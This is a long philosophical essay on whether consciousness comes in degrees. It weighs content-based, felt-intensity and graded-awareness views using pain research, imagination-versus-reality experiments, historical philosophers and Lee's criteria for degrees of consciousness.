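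The example suits the content view well because the letter's faintness comes entirely from the ink. The drowsy reader's R, by contrast, is meant to be faint only in how it strikes him. A defender of the content view seems to have only two replies. She can suggest that we have overlooked a difference in how the R looks to him, such as a slight waver or a duller white around it. Or she can deny that his experience *of the letter* is any less vivid, and attribute the difference to his heavy limbs and wandering thoughts. In real drowsiness, both replies are quite likely to be true. A cleaner test would be a case in which we can check the possible differences one at a time.

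### What a vivid red presents

Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato, closes her eyes and imagines it in exactly the same shade. The imagined red is much less vivid than the red she saw. If vividness is part of content, the tomato must seem to have some property in one experience that it doesn't seem to have in the other. What is that property?

Colour can't explain the difference in vividness between seeing a tomato and imagining it in the same shade. A shade is a particular combination of hue, saturation and brightness, so if the shades match, then saturation and brightness, two of the most likely factors behind visual intensity, match as well. Contrast may explain some cases, because imagined objects often have no particular background. But someone could imagine the tomato on the same white plate she saw it on, and if the red and the white both match what she saw, the contrast between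 them does too.

A better answer is that the shades never matched. Riley and Davies draw on Lee's account of *precision*, which is granularity in colour experience. On this account, you see a specific shade when you look straight at something red, but only red when you see it from the corner of your eye. You may likewise imagine the tomato as red without imagining a specific shade. An image can leave the shade largely unspecified, as anyone who has tried to buy matching paint from memory knows. A representationalist can say that faint images are always less precise in this way, so they never have quite the same content as vivid perceptions.

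This imprecision probably explains much of the difference between seeing and imagining. But if the woman sees the tomato from the corner of her eye, far enough out that her experience leaves open as wide a range of reds as her image does, seeing it still seems to differ from imagining it. If part of the remaining difference is in vividness, imprecision is not the whole explanation.

Vividness in general can't be a matter of whether an object seems to be there. Perhaps the seen tomato also seems to be there, on the table in front of her, while the imagined one does not. Seeming to be there is part of an experience's content, and it helps to distinguish seeing from imagining. But she can imagine the tomato more vividly on one occasion than on another without its seeming to be there on either, and the R seems to both readers to be there on the page.

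The remaining option is that experiences present intensity itself, as a further property alongside colour and shape. We then have to ask what has this property. If the tomato has it, a faint image presents the tomato as somehow weak or washed out, but people with faint imagery don't describe what they imagine that way. Philosophy Talk's *What Is a “Vivid” Mental Image?* makes a similar point about the suggestion that see-through curtains and ghosts are easy to imagine because imagination is gauzy. The curtain's transparency is distinct from any lack of vividness in the image, so a person can imagine a ghost vividly or a solid man faintly.

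Finding that vivid experiences have stronger neural activity behind them doesn't settle whether vividness is part of content, because a strong signal need not represent anything strong. The word "red" printed in larger letters doesn't name a deeper red. The size of a symbol can carry content, though, if it systematically stands for something, as on maps where larger lettering means a larger town. Amplitude in the visual system might stand for contrast in this way. But if it did so in imagination too, the weak activity behind a faint image would represent the tomato as low in contrast, and we have assumed that the contrasts match.

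Riley and Davies offer an account of imagery that needs no extra property of the tomato. They suggest that a person uses her beliefs and expectations to form a model of how something should look, and that her image is vivid to the extent that it matches this model. For colour, they take the recognised range of colours most similar to the imagined colour and divide the degree of similarity by the size of that range. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to a range of size 1 scores 0.9, while one equally similar to a range of size 3 scores 0.3.

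On this account, two people could have identical images that differed in vividness because they expected different things. Riley and Davies treat a similar consequence as a problem for a rival view, on which vividness depends on how available sensory memories were when the person formed the image. Their own account seems to share the problem. If the consequence is acceptable after all, vividness can vary at fixed content, but only as the same portrait can be a better or worse likeness depending on whom it is meant to depict. That would give no reason to think that either person was more conscious of the tomato.

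A representationalist can also stop looking for an extra property and appeal to the manner in which an experience represents. Seeing and imagining would then present the same red in different ways. Martinis, comparing perception with thought, argues that differences in content cannot fully explain why the two feel different, which is some reason to look beyond content here as well. But if vividness belongs to the manner of representing, it is no longer part of content in the sense that matters for minimal pairs. And since the alert and the drowsy reader both *see* the R, a difference between seeing and imagining can't distinguish their experiences. The representationalist would need a manner of seeing that comes in degrees, and it is hard to tell how that differs from Morales's claim that felt intensity is a magnitude of experiences in its own right.

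## The view that felt intensity is separate from content

If intensity is a magnitude of the experience and not part of what the experience presents, the two readers could see exactly the same black R while the alert one sees it more intensely. An early version of this idea appears in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where David Hume divided everything in the mind into *impressions*, such as sensations and emotions, and *ideas*, the fainter copies we use in remembering, imagining and thinking. He held that an impression and its idea differ only in force and vivacity. On his view, the red that someone pictures in the dark is the same red she saw in sunshine, but less vivid.

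Force is hard to define. Hume also called it liveliness, firmness, steadiness, violence and influence, which don't sound like names for one thing. Jorge Morales Ladrón de Guevara's dissertation, *The Strength of the Mind* (2018), draws on two readings of the word. On the first, force is intrinsic, so a person could tell how much of it an experience has by examining that experience alone. On the second, force is functional, and an experience has more of it if it affects the rest of the mind more strongly. A defender of the all-or-none view could accept most of what the functional reading offers, because a difference in effects is a difference in what people do with an experience. The intrinsic reading allows experiences with the same content and use to differ in force, but we seem unable to describe that difference except by repeating that one experience is livelier.

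Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought it nonsense that sensing, remembering, believing and imagining the same object could differ only in the strength of one idea. *Imagery*, a recent review of research on images and perception, adds that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and can sometimes summon images and move them around at will. These are good objections to the claim that seeing and imagining differ only in force, but not to the claim that experiences have force.

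### Mental strength

Morales keeps the second claim and drops the first. He proposes that every conscious sensory experience has some *mental strength*, a magnitude that determines how intensely the person feels it, or how much of her stream of consciousness it takes up. Strength rises from zero as an experience begins. He compares it with temperature rather than length, because we can rank a toothache above a headache but probably can't say it is twice as strong.

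If we can only rank experiences by strength, there is no fact about what share of the total weight the letter has in the first section's illustration. Morales's own suggestion that simultaneous experiences share a limited total also becomes difficult to take literally, since we can't add up quantities that we can only rank. He could say instead that when one experience becomes stronger, others tend to become weaker.

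Morales begins with pain, where strength has several sources. Someone may rate a paper cut and a pinprick as equally intense but find the cut nastier and harder to ignore. People who *catastrophise*, dwelling on a pain and fearing that it means something serious, rate their pains as more intense than other people with similar ailments do. The strength of a mental image depends instead on its brightness and other sensory properties, the clarity, number and salience of its details, its stability, and how far the imagined thing seems to be present. An image in faint colours can therefore still be strong if it is very stable. Morales thinks that all these sources affect a single quantity, which pains, images and perceptions have in common, though he doesn't think that the sources simply add up.

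Morales argues for a single quantity mainly on the grounds that a strong experience of one kind can weaken experiences of another. It can even "blind" us to them, as when a person lost in a daydream doesn't notice the room she is in. Colour and pitch don't interfere with each other in this way. He infers that sights, sounds and pains must have something in common through which they compete.

Competition between pains and sights is weaker evidence that they share a single kind of intensity than it may seem. Heavy rain reduces the number of people in a park, although rain and people are not amounts of the same thing. Pains and sights might interfere with each other only because both need attention. One of Morales's predictions would help test this explanation. Trying to picture something can distract a person from pain, and he expects it to bring less relief to people who can't form mental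 images, even if they try just as hard. If the relief came only from the effort of attention, equal effort should bring equal relief.

He also denies that strength is attention. Attending is something a person does, whereas strength is a property of her experience. We attend to a stubbed toe because it hurts, and it would be odd to say that it hurts because we attend to it. Distraction weakens pain only within limits, and full attention doesn't make a mild pain excruciating. Strength also differs from standing out. You see each dot on a polka-dot dress with some strength, even though no dot stands out from the others.

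Strength doesn't sort mental states into types either, contrary to what Hume hoped, because a daydream can be stronger than a perception. Morales Ladrón de Guevara compares experiences to the buildings in a skyline. The Flatiron Building in New York once towered over its neighbours and no longer does, though its height hasn't changed. Similarly, a mild headache may be prominent when you are reading alone and hardly noticeable in a lively conversation. In this report's terms, height corresponds to vividness and prominence to focus. The comparison is incomplete because a "blinding" pain is supposed to make other experiences weaker in themselves, whereas a new skyscraper doesn't make older buildings shorter.

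If the theory is right, experiences have a centre and a periphery because some are stronger than others, so attention doesn't have to keep arranging them. It would also explain why a bad headache gives us more reason to take an aspirin than a slight one does, and why it is easier to tell what a strong experience is like than a weak one. But if the alert reader's experience of the R had all these effects, the two readers would no longer do the same things with it.

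### An amount of consciousness or a feature of it

Morales Ladrón de Guevara gives a "resolute 'yes'" to the question of whether particular experiences come in degrees of consciousness. He does so because he takes the question to be about how intense the experiences are, and experiences can obviously be more or less intense.

He is less sure about whole people. Suppose a patient with severe brain damage can't respond to anyone but has one isolated experience that is stronger than all of a drowsy person's experiences put together. If we measure how conscious someone is by adding up strengths, the patient is more conscious than the drowsy person. He suspects this sounds wrong because the drowsy person can talk, remember and respond, and we confuse these abilities with experience. He may be right, but his comparison with temperature again doesn't allow strengths to be added.

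Even for a single experience, intensity might be a feature of consciousness that comes in degrees, rather than a degree of consciousness itself. Even if every experience must have some strength, strength need not be an amount of consciousness, just as every tree must have some height but height is not an amount of treehood. To show that greater strength means more consciousness, Morales would have to show that being conscious *consists* in having mental strength, or meet some other test such as Lee's criteria. He argues that all experiences share the property of strength, which is a weaker claim. As it stands, his theory describes a very general degreed feature of consciousness.

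### Two intensities in one pain

In *Pain Intensities*, Soland distinguishes a pain's *sensory intensity*, roughly how strong it is as a sensation, from its *affective intensity*, which is how unpleasant it is. She cites an experiment by Valentini and colleagues (2013), who used laser stimuli to cause pain and hypnotic suggestion to change it. According to Soland, they found that suggestion could alter the affective intensity independently of the sensory intensity. She concludes that a theory of pain has to account for both intensities.

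Morales accepts that the sensory intensity of a pain and its unpleasantness can vary independently, and describes cases where one is reduced without the other. People with *pain asymbolia* report feeling a pinprick much as others do, but they don't find it unpleasant. Dental patients given the painkiller fentanyl reported that electrical stimulation of their nerves was less intense than without the drug but just as unpleasant. He replies that both contribute to the experience's overall strength, which is arguably lower than normal in all these cases.

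This reply depends on evidence that people feel an overall strength. Overall strength might instead be a summary of separate properties, in the way that "awkward to carry" summarizes a parcel's weight and bulk. Suppose one pain is intense but hardly unpleasant, and another is slight but very nasty. If people readily agree about which is stronger overall, and the stronger pain also crowds out other experiences more, Morales's single quantity will look real. If they ask "stronger in what way?", it will look more like a summary. The hypnosis result by itself is compatible with either outcome.

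Soland (2021) argues in *Does Loudness Represent Sound Intensity?* that loudness doesn't represent any feature of a sound wave. She argues that it is a *quantitative character*, her term for an aspect of what an experience is like that depends on how much attention the underlying perceptual representation receives. She contrasts this with *qualitative character*, which is experienced as a quality and not as an intensity.

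Soland treats the sensory intensity of pain the same way. Pains are hard to ignore, and they weaken when a demanding task draws attention away from them. Harmless stimuli also activate the network of brain regions that scientists once thought was specific to pain. She therefore follows researchers who think the network responds to whatever is most salient, and she proposes that a pain feels intense because its neural representation takes up a lot of attentional processing.

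Morales's point about the stubbed toe doesn't refute Soland. We may deliberately attend to the toe only after it hurts, but the brain could already have been devoting resources to the injury before we felt anything, and Morales allows that unconscious attention might help bring a pain to awareness. A whisper is more of a problem for Soland, because someone alone in a dark house may give it all her attention and it still sounds quiet. Soland could reply that a weak signal receives little processing however hard the person listens, but then we need a measure of processing that doesn't just track the strength of the signal.

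Burgess (2026), in *Pains You Can't Ignore*, also appeals to attention, defining a pain's intensity as the degree to which it demands involuntary attention. He says that this degree depends on *how* the pain is represented, not on *what* is represented. Both accounts let intensity vary at fixed content without treating it as a basic magnitude of experience. They also make it easier to doubt that consciousness comes in degrees, because one can accept their claims about attention and still deny that a person in worse pain is more conscious.

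### Adding an image to a percept

Morales's view requires mental images and perceptions to have the same kind of strength, and experiments have tested something close to this. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects onto it. They mistook the pictures for their own mental images. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to report a faint striped pattern when they were imagining a matching one. But those people knew that real patterns might appear, and they may have been watching for them.

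Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by surprising each participant only once. They recruited 400 people online and kept 272, mainly excluding those who could barely tell the patterns apart or who reported the wrong one. Each participant looked at flickering visual noise and imagined stripes that tilted to the left or the right, then rated how vivid the image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise until they were just about detectable, tilted either the same way as the imagined stripes or the opposite way. After rating their image again, participants said whether real stripes had been on the screen.

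The experimenters compared three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | "Real" answers when the image matches | Vividness when the answer is "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Images and percepts stay separate | No more frequent | No higher |
| The brain discounts what it intends to imagine | Less frequent | Lower |
| The two signals mix | More frequent | Higher |
| Result | 41%, against 25% without a match | 3.12, against 2.16 for "imagined" |

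The results fit the third hypothesis. In Dijkstra and Fleming's model, the strength of the experience is *V* + *αX*, where *V* is the signal from imagination, *X* is the signal from the eyes and *α* sets how much *X* counts. The person judges that the stripes are real if the total is above a threshold, which the model sets at 2.5. For example, if *α* is 1, *V* is 1.8 and *X* is 1, each signal is below the threshold, but the total is 2.8, so the person judges that the stripes are real.

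Participants might have been rating the real stripes instead of the ones they imagined. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment with 339 people, in which no stripes ever appeared. Those who wrongly said there had been real stripes still gave higher vividness ratings than those who correctly said there had been none (2.8 against 2.29).

The two experiments together allow a rough check on whether the signals mix. About 40 people in the second experiment, or 12%, mistook an image for real stripes. If an image and a percept never combined, but either could lead someone to answer "real" on its own, a 12% chance from the image and a 25% chance from the percept would lead about 34% of people with matching images to say "real" (1 − 0.88 × 0.75). The actual figure of 41% is higher, but not by much for a group of 146. The vividness ratings are clearer evidence of mixing. If the signals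 were separate, the gap in vividness should have been smaller in the first experiment, where many "real" answers came from the stripes on the screen. It was nearly twice as large, though some participants rating the wrong thing might explain part of that.

One result fits the model less well. Among people in the first experiment whose images matched the real stripes, those who thought the stripes were imagined had rated their images on the earlier trials as *more* vivid than the others had. If everyone had the same threshold, people with more vivid images should have been more likely to say "real". Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a good threshold. This is plausible, but it means that the threshold must differ from person to person.

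They also reanalysed brain scans from 35 people who had rated how vividly they imagined things and how visible briefly shown pictures were. Activity in the same frontal regions and in the anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, tracked both ratings. A program trained to tell high ratings from low ones in one task was right only 52 or 53% of the time in the other, where guessing would give 50%. This is slight evidence for a common code for strength that doesn't depend on content, and they point out that the activity might reflect attention.

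In 2025 Dijkstra and her colleagues reported a further study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, participants lay in a scanner and imagined tilted stripes while judging whether real ones were on the screen. Real stripes appeared on half the trials. Participants reported stripes more often when they were looking for the same pattern they were imagining. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region towards the bottom of the brain, reflected the combined strength of what participants imagined and what they saw, and predicted on individual trials whether they would confuse the two. The researchers think the anterior insula compares this activity with a threshold. They have yet to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real.

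Hume was therefore partly right that strength helps to separate seeing from imagining, but it may not be the only cue. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagined a pink elephant very vividly would probably not think it was real. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, including Dijkstra and Morales, are investigating whether the brain also has a dedicated signal for reality (*How does your brain know what's real?*, 2026). In a preliminary analysis of existing scans, they identified regions that may distinguish perception from imagination regardless of content.

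The experiments support a common scale for images and percepts, at least within vision, but they give less support to the claim that strength is separate from content. When real stripes appear behind imagined ones, the stripes may look darker against the noise. The stronger experience would then differ in content from the weaker one, and the brain could be adding up represented contrast.

### Intensity as something represented

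Representationalists can generalise this point and treat intensity as a magnitude that experiences present, as they present size or colour. For example, Brian Cutter and Michael Tye hold that a pain represents a disturbance in the body, including its location and intensity. A stronger pain would then just be an experience of a more intense disturbance.

Morales objects that this can't explain how distraction affects pain. Suppose that the disturbance in a stubbed toe measures 5 units and that a distracted person feels only 3. A representationalist will say that she represents the disturbance less accurately when she isn't attending to it. But inaccurate estimates should sometimes be too high, so distracted people should sometimes feel 7, and they don't. Morales thinks it would be bizarre if inattention always produced errors in the same direction.

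Such a bias is not so strange. When a signal is unreliable, it is sensible to lean on what is usually the case, and the body is usually undamaged. Suppose the brain estimates the disturbance as

*w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × usual level,

where *w* is higher the more reliable the signal is. If the usual level is 1 and attention raises *w* to nearly 1, the person feels about 5. If distraction lowers *w* to a half, she feels 3. The two explanations make different predictions for someone who expects severe pain. With an expected level of 9, distraction would *raise* the estimate to 7, whereas if attention acts directly on strength, as Morales believes, distraction should still weaken the pain. In any case, his argument concerns experiments that keep the *stimulus* constant, and a constant stimulus doesn't guarantee constant content.

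Soland raises a different objection. Heat becomes painful at about 108°F. If intensity represented temperature, the step from 106°F to 108°F should feel as small as the step from 104°F to 106°F, but the intensity rises sharply. This is a strong argument against the idea that pain represents temperature. It is weaker against Cutter and Tye, who can say that pain represents a threat to the body, and that the threat rises sharply where the pain begins.

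Hearing provides a simpler test, because a loud sound can be faint to a distant listener. Suppose a woman hears a trumpet from a hundred metres away. She can tell that the player is blowing hard, so her experience presents a loud trumpet, but it isn't intense. In open air, a trumpet that measures 100 decibels at one metre would measure about 60 at a hundred metres, roughly the level of someone talking beside her. The trumpet doesn't feel far more intense than the voice, as it should if intensity were the represented loudness of the source.

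The representationalist can reasonably reply that the woman's experience presents both how loud the trumpet is and how strong the sound is where she is standing. Similarly, a coin seen at an angle looks round but also takes up an oval patch of the view. Felt intensity can then be the represented strength of the sound at the listener's ears. The distant trumpet shows that felt intensity isn't the represented loudness of the source, but it doesn't show that felt intensity is separate from content.

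We could try to hold both of these magnitudes fixed. Suppose two people hear the same fire alarm from the same distance, and one is wide awake while the other is barely conscious of his surroundings. Each adjusts a tone until it sounds as loud as the alarm, and they choose the same setting. If the alarm still strikes the drowsy man less, Morales can say that his experience has the same content but less strength. But the matching settings don't show that the contents are the same. Drowsiness might make both the alarm and the tone sound quieter to him, and he would still choose the same setting, just as someone in sunglasses can correctly match two shades of grey. A better test would compare two sounds within one person's experience while she attends to only one of them.

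## The view that awareness itself comes in degrees

Awareness might vary in strength while its content stays the same, just as two people can hold the same rope, one with a tighter grip. Both readers would then be aware of the same black R with the same broken foot, but the alert reader's awareness of it would be stronger.

This is close to Morales's view, and the two may differ only in where they place the magnitude. But a graded relation has one advantage over felt intensity, because what Lee calls *awareness theories* provide the premise Morales's theory needed to connect the strength of an experience with its being conscious at all. On these theories, a creature is conscious because it stands in a special awareness relation to something, and what its experience is like depends on both the relation and what it is aware of. If the relation can be stronger or weaker, a person who stands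 in it more strongly has more of what makes her conscious.

The argument requires a kind of awareness that nobody can have without having an experience, and the ordinary word "aware" is broader than that. Silva and Siscoe point out in *Awareness by Degree* that people are aware of many facts they aren't experiencing in any way. Someone who has learned her multiplication tables is aware that six times four is 24 even when asleep. In this sense, two sleepers might differ in how aware they are of a fact, though neither is conscious of it.

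Phrases such as "dimly aware" and "vividly aware" are also weaker evidence that awareness comes in degrees than they seem. Silva and Siscoe borrow a distinction from the philosopher Julien Dutant between the quantity of a thing and its quality. An article can be half or completely written, depending on how much of it exists, and it can also be well or badly written, which is a different scale. "Vividly aware" could work like "well written". The alert reader would then have a better, or at least livelier, awareness of the R without having more awareness of it.

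### More marks or clearer marks

Philosophers have long argued about degrees of awareness. In his *Metaphysics* (1739), Alexander Baumgarten asked how one clear perception could be clearer than another. He held that a perception contains *marks*, the features by which we recognise a thing and tell it from others. A perception with six marks is clearer than one with three if all the marks are equally clear, and he called this *extensive* clarity. Two perceptions with the same number of marks can also differ in clarity because the marks of one are clearer, which he called *intensive* clarity.

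Extensive clarity is a matter of content. A reader who notices the stem, the bowl, the leg and the break in the ink is aware of more than a reader who notices only the stem and the bowl. Baumgarten called perceptions with more extensive clarity "vivid", so he belongs with those who treat vividness as part of content. Intensive clarity looks much more like a degree of consciousness at fixed content, because two readers could be aware of exactly the same marks while one of them was aware of every mark more clearly.

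A mark might be clearer to one reader than to another because she perceives further marks within it. The leg of the R, for example, might be clearer to the alert reader because she notices its slant, its thickness and the roughness of its edge, which the drowsy reader misses. If a mark could become clearer only by gaining marks of its own, intensive clarity would be extensive clarity at a lower level, and it couldn't vary once we had fixed the granularity of the experience. For intensive clarity to be something more, there must be marks with no further marks inside them, such as the blackness of one small patch of ink, and even these must be able to differ in clarity. Baumgarten's distinction therefore shows where a difference in degree would have to appear, but it doesn't show that there is one.

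Immanuel Kant discussed degrees of consciousness in response to an argument for immortality. Moses Mendelssohn had argued that the soul can't perish by breaking up as a body does, because it has no parts. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), at B414–415, Kant answered that a thing without parts can still fade. The warmth of a stone, for example, isn't made of parts, but it can decrease. Kant called such a magnitude *intensive*, and he claimed that even consciousness always has a degree, which can always become smaller. A soul could thus pass through infinitely many lower degrees and vanish without breaking up.

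Kant rules out a lowest degree of consciousness above zero, so a theory on which consciousness switches on at full strength would contradict him. His view doesn't require consciousness to keep halving without ever reaching zero, since a quantity that falls steadily from 1 to 0 in a minute also passes through infinitely many values on the way.

In a footnote, Kant adds that even some obscure representations involve some degree of consciousness, though not enough for us to remember them. He thinks we couldn't distinguish among them as we do without it. His example is a musician who strikes many notes at once while improvising. This comes close to a difference in awareness without a difference in detail, since the musician must register each note precisely enough to play it. But Kant's standard for clarity is whether a person is conscious of the difference between things, which has more to do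 with noticing one's own perceptions than with there being something it is like to have them. Someone who denies that awareness comes in degrees could also say that the musician's hands respond to notes he doesn't experience.

### Three criteria

Experiences vary in many ways that have nothing to do with how conscious anyone is, so we need a test for telling which variations count. Lee proposes three criteria that a degreed property must meet if its degrees are to be degrees of consciousness. Put informally, they are:

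- *Threshold*: something is conscious if and only if it has the property to a degree above zero.
- *Difference*: if two things have the property to different degrees, they differ in what it is like to be them.
- *Similarity*: other things being equal, the closer two things are in degree, the more alike they are in respect of consciousness.

The threshold here is zero, and is unrelated to the amount of neural activity needed to start an experience. For a single experience, we can replace "what it is like to be them" with "what it is like to have them". Loudness fails the first criterion because someone who hears nothing can still see. The awareness of facts that Silva and Siscoe discuss also fails it, because people have that awareness while asleep.

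Vividness, focus and concentration don't meet the three criteria equally well. Vividness, understood as how strongly a content is *felt*, seems to meet all of them. An experience that wasn't felt at all wouldn't be an experience, a difference in how strongly something is felt is a difference in what it is like, and a faint experience is more like a slightly fainter one than like an overwhelming one. It is least clear that vividness meets the threshold criterion, which requires every experience, however pale or dull, to have some vividness. Vividness would also fail this criterion if we defined it by its effects, because unconscious perceptions can have effects too.

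Focus has trouble with similarity. The focus of a content is its share of the total weight. Imagine a patient going under an anaesthetic for whom the hum of a machine is the last thing left. As the weight of the hum falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, its share stays at 100%, because there are no other contents. A hum about to vanish would therefore be as far from unconsciousness as a deafening one that filled the patient's whole mind. Focus also can't make one person more conscious overall than another, though it can describe how a person's awareness is distributed. The shares always add up to 1, so if we measured how conscious people are by adding their shares, every conscious person would get the same score.

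Concentration has the same problem as before, because the fading hum would get the top score. It also fails the difference criterion, because it depends on how we count contents. To treat concentration as a degree of consciousness, one would first have to show that experience has its own units, so that there is only one correct way to count its contents.

Vividness is thus the best candidate, but meeting the informal version of the criteria isn't enough, because the felt length of an experience seems to meet them too. Every experience seems to last for some time, a long ache feels different from a short one, and aches of nearly the same length are more alike. Yet nobody thinks a long dull ache is more conscious than a short one. The criteria must be combined with Lee's underlying idea that to be more conscious is to have more of whatever consciousness is. Consciousness presumably isn't duration.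 Whether it is vividness, or a kind of awareness that appears as vividness, depends on the correct theory of consciousness.

### Awareness of one's own experience

Higher-order theories explain consciousness as awareness of one's own mental states. On these theories, the alert reader consciously sees the R because she is suitably aware of seeing it. Her awareness might vary in how vivid it represents her seeing as being, or in how strong the awareness itself is.

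If one reader is aware of her seeing as vivid and the other isn't, their higher-order states differ in content, even though both may represent the letter in the same way. A representationalist could fairly say that content still explains the difference between the readers, and that we had been checking the wrong content. Awareness itself varies only in the second case, where both readers represent their own seeing alike but one is more strongly aware of it.

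Experimenters often use a person's confidence to measure this subjective awareness, since someone who consciously sees a letter is usually fairly sure what it is, and confidence comes in fine gradations. But David Rosenthal, a leading defender of higher-order theories, argues in *Consciousness and confidence* (2019) that confidence is a less reliable guide than asking people what they experience, and that it also runs into difficulties as a measure of degrees. In unusual cases, people have some confidence even when their perception is wholly unconscious.

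Confidence can be a poor guide to how aware someone is. If the drowsy reader has read the page before, he may be certain that the letter is an R while barely aware of it, and the alert reader, who hasn't read the page, may be less sure. Confidence depends on everything a person knows, not only on what she is experiencing. Asking her to report her experience avoids this problem, but "it seems faint" can still describe either the letter or her awareness of it.

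William Lycan, who has also defended a higher-order theory, accepts degrees of awareness but takes phenomenal consciousness to be the one kind of consciousness without degrees. In the IAI article *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, he allows that perceptual consciousness is graded, because some animals take in more information per second than others, make more distinctions or have more senses, all of which are differences in content. He also recognises *state consciousness*, the awareness of one's own mental states. According to Conscious Entities' review of the article, he thinks it can be dim or vivid, mainly because we give our mental states more or less attention. But he holds that whenever someone has any degree of this awareness, there is something it is like for her.

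The review objects that this shows only that one has either some phenomenal consciousness or none, and leaves open whether the amount can vary. That seems right. Lycan's premise is half of the threshold criterion, and it holds both for properties that come in degrees and for properties that don't. A rod with any bend at all is bent, but it can be more or less bent. Having one child is enough to make someone a parent, and a mother of five is no more of a parent than a mother of one. Lycan needs phenomenal consciousness to be like parenthood, but his premise would be just as true if consciousness were like being bent.

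His own theory makes the comparison with the rod tempting. If there is something it is like to see the R *because* the reader is aware of seeing it, and her awareness can be stronger, we would naturally expect the result to be stronger too, but it doesn't have to be, since a cause or basis can vary while what depends on it stays the same. A commenter on Lycan's article tries to show that what it is like does vary by saying that Bach's music was once a mere sequence of sounds for him and is now much more. But someone who has learned to hear a melody return in another voice hears something he didn't hear before, so the content changes in this example.

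### Attention, acquaintance and the workspace

Attentional theories offer a simple argument for degrees of consciousness. If being conscious of a letter is the same as attending to it in the right way, and a person can attend to it more or less, then she can be more or less conscious of it. Lopez argues that attention and consciousness are connected closely enough for degrees of attention to support degrees of consciousness, but doesn't equate them, since some attention seems to be unconscious.

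Relational theories, also called naive realism, offer the purest version of graded awareness. On these theories, seeing a letter consists in standing in a relation to the letter itself, often called *acquaintance*, rather than in representing it. Most people who use the word seem to think of acquaintance as all or none, but a relational theorist could allow it to be stronger or weaker. Two readers could then see the same letter from the same angle and in the same light, and one could be more strongly acquainted with it without any difference in the letter or how it looks from there.

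This proposal is weak because it explains so little. When someone grips a rope more tightly, we can measure the extra force. A relational theorist who says that one reader's acquaintance is stronger needs to explain what the extra strength does. If it makes the letter easier to remember or harder to ignore, a defender of the all-or-none view will attribute these effects to attention. If it does nothing, calling the acquaintance "stronger" only names the difference we were trying to explain.

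Global workspace theory gives different answers for subjects and for what they are conscious of. Lee treats it as a *container theory*, on which a subject is conscious because it has a workspace whose information is available to memory, reasoning and other systems, and what it is like to be the subject depends on what the workspace contains. Whether one *subject* can be more conscious than another therefore depends on whether one workspace can be more of a workspace than another, perhaps by serving more systems. But whether a subject can be more conscious *of the R* depends on whether the brain can broadcast the R to different extents.

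The threshold for broadcasting that *The Negative Semantic Argument* stresses leaves room for degrees above it, as the example of the burning log showed. A commenter on Conscious Entities compares consciousness to laser light, which appears only under special conditions but can then be more or less powerful. With invented figures and a threshold of 5, we can compare a laser with an ordinary light switch:

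| Strength of signal | Output if broadcasting is like a switch | Output if it is like a laser |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 |

Both columns show nothing below the threshold and something above it. But the difference between a signal of 6 from the R in one reader and 8 in the other matters only with the laser. To find out which column is right, experimenters would have to compare signals that are all strong enough to start a broadcast.

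Even the laser column yields degrees of consciousness only if the theory holds that consciousness is availability itself, so that more availability is more consciousness. A theorist may instead hold that for a content to be conscious is for it to be available to *enough* systems, in which case availability beyond that threshold would not make the content more conscious.

The second version also allows readers who make the same use of the letter to differ in how conscious they are of it, because availability is a capacity and people don't use all of their capacities. Both readers might glance at the R, turn the page and never think of it again, although the alert reader could have described it to a friend while humming a tune and the drowsy reader couldn't. According to this version, the alert reader would be more conscious of the R, even though the two match in content and actual use. Hohwy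 might reply that neither what someone does with an experience nor what she could do with it is part of the experience.

Lee claims that most theories entail degrees of consciousness. The higher-order, attentional and workspace theories each lend this claim some support, and integrated information theory entails degrees almost by definition, because it assigns an amount of consciousness to each system. But in nearly every case, whether a theory entails degrees depends on a further choice, such as whether extra availability counts as more consciousness. A theory can also entail that people are more conscious than mice, because a human workspace serves more systems, without entailing anything about whether one of two people looking at the same letter is more conscious of it.

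### Letters that are slightly conscious

Degrees of awareness would also complicate a well-known argument about how much we experience. In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people twelve letters in three rows of four for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four. But when a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have briefly retained about nine of the twelve.

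The philosopher Ned Block inferred that people experience nearly all of the letters, although they can report only a few. On this view, experience *overflows* access. Block's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the alternatives. Van Gulick (2008), in *What if phenomenal consciousness admits of degrees?*, points out that if phenomenal consciousness has degrees, and can be partial and indeterminate, we may need to reconsider both the supposed evidence for overflow and the range of alternatives.

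If awareness comes in degrees, we no longer have to choose between saying that a person experienced the R in the bottom corner and saying that she didn't, because she may have experienced it slightly. But this could mean at least three things. She may have had a clear experience of something vague, such as a dark shape that could have been any letter, which is a difference in content. There may be no fact as to whether she experienced the R, which is indeterminacy. Or she may have been slightly aware of the R itself, including its stem, bowl and leg. Only the third is the kind of graded awareness that could distinguish our two readers.

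Sperling's result doesn't settle which option is right. It shows that detailed information about most of the letters survived for a moment somewhere in the visual system. The third option looks attractive if that information was already in experience, but the first is enough if the tone brought it into experience. Van Gulick's point is therefore a better reason to be cautious about Block's argument than to believe that awareness comes in degrees.

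### The demand for a minimal pair

Someone unconvinced by any of these theories may ask for a minimal pair to show that consciousness comes in degrees. This would be two experiences that differ in how conscious they are and in nothing else. Lee replies that the demand is unreasonable, because a difference in degree of consciousness will always bring other differences with it.

Part of this follows from the difference criterion. Lee compares the relation between subjectivity and phenomenal character to that between hue and colour. Two scarves can't differ in hue without differing in colour, because hue is an aspect of colour. Similarly, two people can't differ in degree of consciousness and be exactly alike in what it is like to be them. If the critic is asking for a pair with the same phenomenal character, Lee's view rules that pair out, and it is unfair to count its absence against him.

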